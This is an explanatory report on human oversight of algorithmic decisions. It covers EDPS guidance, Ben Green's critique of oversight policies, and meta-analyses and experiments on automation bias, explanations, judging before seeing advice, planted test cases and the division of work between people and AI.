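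In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed measures that address causes of poor oversight that the AI Act leaves vague. The guidance is not binding and expressly does not interpret the law. It begins with working conditions, such as stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours. The EDPS cites content moderators who must judge disturbing images within seconds, often without psychological support.

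Organisations should give overseers enough time for the judgement they have to make. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver has committed an offence. Overseers must be able to override the system without fearing consequences at work. Their training should include examples of the system's failures and explain whether false alarms or missed cases do more harm. For example, a false alarm in fraud detection blocks a legitimate payment, while a missed case in cancer screening may lead to a patient's death.

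The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular external audits of the system and the people overseeing it. One such audit examined VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, and found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly treats this figure as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that police were accepting recommendations without scrutiny.

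For important decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's view. Separate judgements cost more but prevent one reviewer's error from influencing the other. Such influence affected the reports of a descent on the Vincennes. Where there are too many decisions to review, staff can check a sample. The EDPS warns that staff who do this often find errors only after they have done harm, and may never find those outside the sample.

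Another proposal comes from airport security, where Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends it to keep people alert. It would also help with the problem of proof, because an employer that planted wrong outputs among real ones, and removed them before they took effect, would know how often each overseer caught the planted errors. A regulator could then ask for those figures instead of trying to reconstruct an overseer's state of mind.

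### Green's objection to human oversight policies

All these proposals assume that oversight can work if employers organise it properly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan rejects that assumption as a basis for regulation. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world and sorted them into three types.

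| Type of policy | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Green argues that none of the three gives reliable protection. The first type does not cover most controversial government systems, because a person already makes the final decision, and an agency can evade it by adding a token reviewer. The SCHUFA judgment, which came after he wrote, has made that evasion riskier in the EU. His objection to the right to human intervention still holds. That right leaves people to complain after the harm has occurred, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

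In his view, the second type fails because people use their discretion badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. People thus make mistakes both when they follow advice and when they reject it, and giving them the final say does not make them better at judging it.

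Policies of the third type do not define "meaningful", but Green finds three common elements. The overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. The ability to disagree is already standard in many courts and agencies. To help overseers understand the algorithm, policymakers recommend explanations of its output, but experiments have found that these can make people trust wrong advice more. Considering all the relevant information is hard because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and people unconsciously give more weight to whatever an algorithm highlights. Judges who see a risk score, for example, may think more about risk and less about other aims.

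Green also criticises guidance under which a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If a system is right in 98% of cases and its overseers change 10% of its outputs to avoid agreeing too often, at least 80% of those changes will be wrong. Green argues that an algorithm that needs many overrides should be improved or abandoned.

Green's evidence shows that legislators cannot take effective oversight for granted, but it does not show that people can never provide it. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and about one in ten of the mid-Atlantic judges did better than the algorithm. It is more useful for regulators to ask what distinguishes such overseers from the rest than to make a blanket judgement about human ability.

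### False security and the moral crumple zone

Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more objective than people and then answer criticism by saying that people have the final word. Austria's employment service described its algorithm as precise and objective, but also as a mere "second opinion". All ten documents Green studied on two types of American risk tool emphasised human discretion.

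This shows that officials use oversight to defend algorithms, but it is harder to know whether they would have abandoned the algorithms without that defence. Green also thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be unjust even if overseers caught every error.

Oversight can also move blame from the people who chose a system to the person who used it last. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

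Green describes a case in Detroit that fits this pattern. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

An operator who is blamed for a system's failure may still be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers kept watching the road. The EDPS recommends that, after such a failure, organisations investigate the design, alerts and procedures before they conclude that an individual's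 mistake was the cause. Doing so need not excuse anyone, and it is more likely to prevent another accident.

### Approval before use

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well independent evidence supports the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, given the stakes.

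| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. When he wrote, none of the policies required testing the combination before deployment.

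In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The first stage puts the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the system and controls the working conditions. However, short laboratory tests may not predict behaviour at work, so monitoring is at least as important as the initial test. The second stage adds democratic consent, but a council can approve a popular system that works badly. Green designed the proposal for governments, so it would need changes before it could apply to private lenders and employers, which the AI Act covers.

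The EDPS partly agrees with Green. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, but as an addition to human oversight.

### Review as a hearing

The strongest defence of human oversight rests on two concerns that a lower error rate does not address. Green acknowledges the argument that justice for an individual can require a person to consider circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee, and that people find evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising.

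If the purpose of human oversight is dignity, the reviewer must listen to the person affected, not just sign off on the decision. This takes time and some power to change the result. Dignity therefore supports a proper hearing for people who want one more than a quick look at every case.

People need information as well as a reviewer to contest a decision. OQ believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her were wrong, but she could not see how the company had used them. The CJEU treated the score as a decision, which brought it under the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". People given this information may notice errors that an overseer with only the file would miss, because they know their own circumstances.

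Human review can also make someone answerable for a decision, if that person could have decided otherwise. An official who had time, evidence and authority can fairly be expected to explain the decision. If the employer withheld them, the official's name on the decision mainly protects the employer, and the people who set the caseload should answer for the decision.

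## How much decision quality is lost, and which remedies reduce the loss

Legislators who require human oversight usually expect it to lead to better decisions, though a hearing may be worth having even if it changes nothing. Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on whether oversight improves decisions. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on one scale and estimates their average.

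*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as an overseer does.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

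Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They expressed the difference as Hedges' $g$, which measures it in standard deviations and includes a small correction for sample size:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means that the combination scores 2.3 points lower.

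In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. They had AI agents find and select the papers and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis: $g$ (95% confidence interval) | 2026 analysis: $g$ (95% confidence interval) |
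|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The comparison with people alone matters to an organisation that cannot let a machine decide, for legal or ethical reasons. An organisation that could let a machine decide also needs the comparison with the better of the two, which researchers seldom provide. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the later analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

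The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers choose the better performer after seeing the results. If a person and a system are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination is then compared with that higher score. An employer may also not know in advance which is better.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The larger loss in the 2026 analysis doesn't support the inference that newer systems had closed the gap. The 2026 figures also need some caution, because the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage and may have missed errors that their AI agents made.

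### When the AI is stronger than the person

The average in the 2024 analysis combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g$ = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g$ = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with AI were 69% accurate. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with AI reached 90%. People working with the AI therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they introduced per 100 bird pictures. They must have caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird pictures, or at least 63%.

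Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

Automation bias does not explain why people reviewing a stronger AI's advice did worse than the AI alone. Their decisions could be less accurate than the AI's only if they overrode it, so where the experiments measured accuracy, people must have lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice. Automation bias can still explain why they did not correct more of the AI's errors.

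The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the two ($g$ = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or images, the estimate was positive (0.19), but the confidence interval included zero. Most oversight consists of choosing whether to accept an output, so the first figure is more relevant.

Neither average predicts the result in a particular workplace. In the 2024 comparison with the better of the two, about 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error.

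### Reviews of automation bias

Older reviews focused more narrowly on how often people make errors by following a computer. In another paper titled *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields. They observed that decision support usually improves overall performance, but that researchers often overlook the new errors it introduces.

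A risk ratio measures the size of such an effect by dividing the share of decisions people get wrong after wrong advice by the share they get wrong without advice. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, people with AI and no warning misjudged 35% of the samples that the AI always got wrong, while people without AI misjudged 4% of them. The risk ratio is therefore about 9, where 1 would mean that the wrong advice did no harm. A high ratio does not mean that an aid is harmful overall, because the ratio excludes cases in which the advice was right.

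Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 recent studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations make AI systems more acceptable but often don't make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Getting people to verify outputs seemed more promising. They selected studies that dealt with automation bias or over-reliance, so their review cannot show how often people rely on AI too little.

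Many experiments use paid online participants who have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined whether this explains why only some studies find automation bias. It identified seven studies in which experts did a task that matched their real work. Three found weak evidence of automation bias and four found none. The stronger evidence came from studies of online workers, or of experts doing unfamiliar tasks.

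This is a comparison of a few studies, not a pooled estimate, and Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies with automation bias but describe ten. Still, the 2026 meta-analysis also found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

However, the mammography experiment with radiologists showed that realistic tasks don't eliminate the problem. A realistic task also still differs from a real job. Experts may try harder in an experiment than online workers do, and harder than they themselves would at the end of a long shift.

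### No pooled estimate for caseloads, targets or blame

Neither meta-analysis estimates the effect of caseload, performance targets, authority to override or fear of blame. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at features such as the task, the participants and the type of AI, and warn that researchers may not have studied the arrangements typical outside the laboratory.

The figure of −0.23 is therefore not an estimate of the loss from human oversight in general. Nobody has a comparable figure for a Polish clerk who must justify every change, or for a doctor who is scored on speed. The evidence on such pressures comes from single organisations, where several conditions differ at once. These pressures could have larger or smaller effects than the factors studied in the meta-analyses.

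### More use of advice, less accurate use of it

Human oversight can also make people more willing to use a system, which affects decisions before anyone overrides one. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students in 2021 and describe the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. The students read short profiles of people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that both were equally accurate on average.

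66% of students preferred the model to the human source when they could not adjust the estimate. Being able to adjust it raised this share by seven percentage points. But the adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. Students were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

One possible reason is that the profile misled the student and the model in the same way. If a pupil with an excellent school record did badly in the test, the model's estimate would be far too high, but it would look reasonable to anyone who had read only the profile. Allegheny County's call workers were in a better position because they had the caller's account, which their tool did not use.

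If people would otherwise ignore a very good model, letting them adjust it could still improve results, even though most adjustments are mistakes. This experiment could not show such a benefit because the alternative was just as accurate as the model.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help an overseer recognise bad advice. If a credit system gives an applicant's debts as the reason for a low score, but the file shows none, the overseer can reject the score. If the overseer cannot check the reason, the explanation may only make the advice more persuasive.

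*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of AI advice with 200 people online. Each person judged whether 12 cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. About half also saw how much the car's features had influenced the advice. The researchers altered some of the data so that only half of the advice was right. On average, each participant abandoned one correct judgement to follow wrong advice, and corrected 0.6 wrong judgements by following right advice.

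The explanations made the system seem more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer abandoned correct judgements (−0.255). But people who found the system transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more abandoned correct judgements (0.428 in total). The net effect of transparency was therefore harmful (0.173).

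This is fairly weak evidence against explanations, because the correlation between receiving an explanation and abandoning correct judgements was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people. Matschak and colleagues also measured trust and responsibility after the task, so some participants may have called the system competent because they had just followed it.

The pooled evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI when its advice came with explanations, but the gain was measured against people working alone, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. If explanations mainly persuade people to follow advice more often, we would expect this larger gain whenever the AI is better than the people it advises, but we would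 also expect explanations to do harm when the advice is bad.

A radiography experiment shows that the benefit of AI feedback depends on the system's accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants received the AI's verdict and a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. On these numbers, the feedback improves accuracy overall if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. The figures measure the combined effect of the verdict and the heatmap, so they do not isolate the heatmap's contribution.

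Explanations take time to read, and they can give an employer false confidence that overseers understand the system. Romeo and Conti warn that both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

### Forced reflection

Another approach is to interrupt overseers so that they don't accept outputs automatically, for example by adding a delay, asking a question or requiring them to give a reason. The weakest version is a reminder to check. In the flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside each direction made no difference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports that such prompts have had little success, and that people sometimes follow wrong advice even after opening the information that contradicts it.

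Stronger versions require the overseer to do something, and their effect depends on which choice takes more work. Polish clerks had to justify disagreeing with the computer, and participants in the emissions experiment who had to type a replacement caught fewer wrong figures. Matschak and colleagues propose instead that people justify abandoning their own first judgement for the system's. Their experiment did not test this requirement, which could also discourage people from accepting good advice.

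If writing a reason for each case takes 30 seconds, an overseer with 100 cases a day needs another 50 minutes. Unless the employer reduces the caseload, overseers will probably find ways to save time, perhaps by writing the same reason for every case.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer before they see the system's is the form of forced reflection with the best recent evidence. They can then compare the advice with their own answer, and a disagreement prompts them to look again. But they may defend their first answer even when the advice is better.

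Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. The AI's recommendation was good in six cases and misleading in six. One group answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise. The other group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could then reread the case and revise.

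| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice improved accuracy by 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading. People who judged first did about as well on these cases as a group that had no AI, so the procedure seems to have prevented most of the harm from misleading advice.

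When the advice was good, judging first lowered accuracy by only one point, which was not statistically significant. If the true loss is one point, the procedure improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is right less than 94% of the time. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 points, the upper end of the confidence interval. With a loss that large, the procedure would be worthwhile only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. For a highly accurate system, the small loss on good advice therefore matters more than the large gain on bad advice.

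The groups also differed in more than the order. People who judged first had to produce an answer of their own, and they saw the recommendation immediately before giving their final answer. Either difference could have contributed to the effect.

Automation also saves much less time under this procedure, because the overseer does the whole task before using the system. A pathologist or a teacher might do this for important cases. A programmer is unlikely to write every command before reading an AI agent's version, and a doctor with 1.2 seconds per claim could not form a judgement at all.

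### Planted test cases

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends planting errors among the cases that overseers review. This lets an employer measure what share of the errors overseers catch, and it gives overseers a reason to keep looking. If a system is right 99% of the time, an overseer who checks carefully will find about one error in 100 cases. Planting five errors among those cases raises the number to about six.

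Measuring one person's catch rate takes many cases with planted errors. If an overseer catches 8 of 20, the true rate could be between about 19% and 64%. If the same person catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to between about 30% and 50%. An employer who plants errors in 2% of cases needs 5,000 cases per overseer to include 100 planted errors. If each case takes five minutes, reviewing those 100 takes more than eight hours.

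It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to a system's failures among the measures that have had little success. In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong suggestions did not make people more careful either. But these failures came without the continuing feedback that airport screeners get on planted weapons. Feedback may help, since people in the puzzle experiments who received it along with a bonus rejected more wrong answers.

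An employer who plants only wrong outputs may also teach overseers to reject too much. Some planted cases should therefore be correct outputs that look surprising, so the employer can also measure the false-override rate. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones. Screeners can practise on pictures of guns, but it is much harder to invent a convincing example of a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

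### Showing uncertainty

A system that shows a confidence level for each decision can direct the overseer's attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. It marks 800 cases as certain, of which 97% are right, and 200 as uncertain, of which 62% are right. The 200 uncertain cases contain 76 of the 100 errors.

Suppose the overseer from the first worked example, with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 5%, reviewed only the 200 uncertain cases. They would repair about 30 errors and introduce about six. About 924 final decisions would be right, compared with 900 without review and 895 if they reviewed every case. This assumes the overseer is as good at uncertain cases as at others, which may be optimistic if those cases are also hard for people.

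In experiments, however, merely displaying a system's confidence has not helped much. It made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays gave them too little weight. People may also find it hard to act on a number, because an overseer who sees "85%" still has to decide whether that is low enough to justify ten minutes of checking.

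People who rely on such figures will look less carefully at cases marked as certain, which in the example still contain 24 errors. The harm is greater if the system often marks wrong answers as certain. A language model's confident tone cannot replace a tested probability, since the assistant in the puzzle experiments explained its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

### Dividing cases between person and machine

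An employer can also use such information to assign each case, or each part of a task, to a person or the machine, so that nobody has to review everything. This avoids the most difficult part of oversight, which is judging a finished answer from a system that is usually better than the overseer. The employer needs to know in advance which cases or parts each handles better.

Researchers have rarely tested assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand; only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did so. Their four results showed an average gain over the better of people or AI alone ($g$ = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is far too wide to establish a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments with some division of labour had better results, both against people alone and against the better of people or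 AI alone. They describe this finding as exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

The best single piece of evidence is the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings when a risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader.

Leaving some cases entirely to the machine would save more work. But nobody would notice a new kind of error in those cases unless the employer kept checking a random sample. In the EU, such decisions could also fall under the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions. People handling the remaining cases would see only the difficult ones, and might gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. The Swedish programme avoided most of these problems because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.
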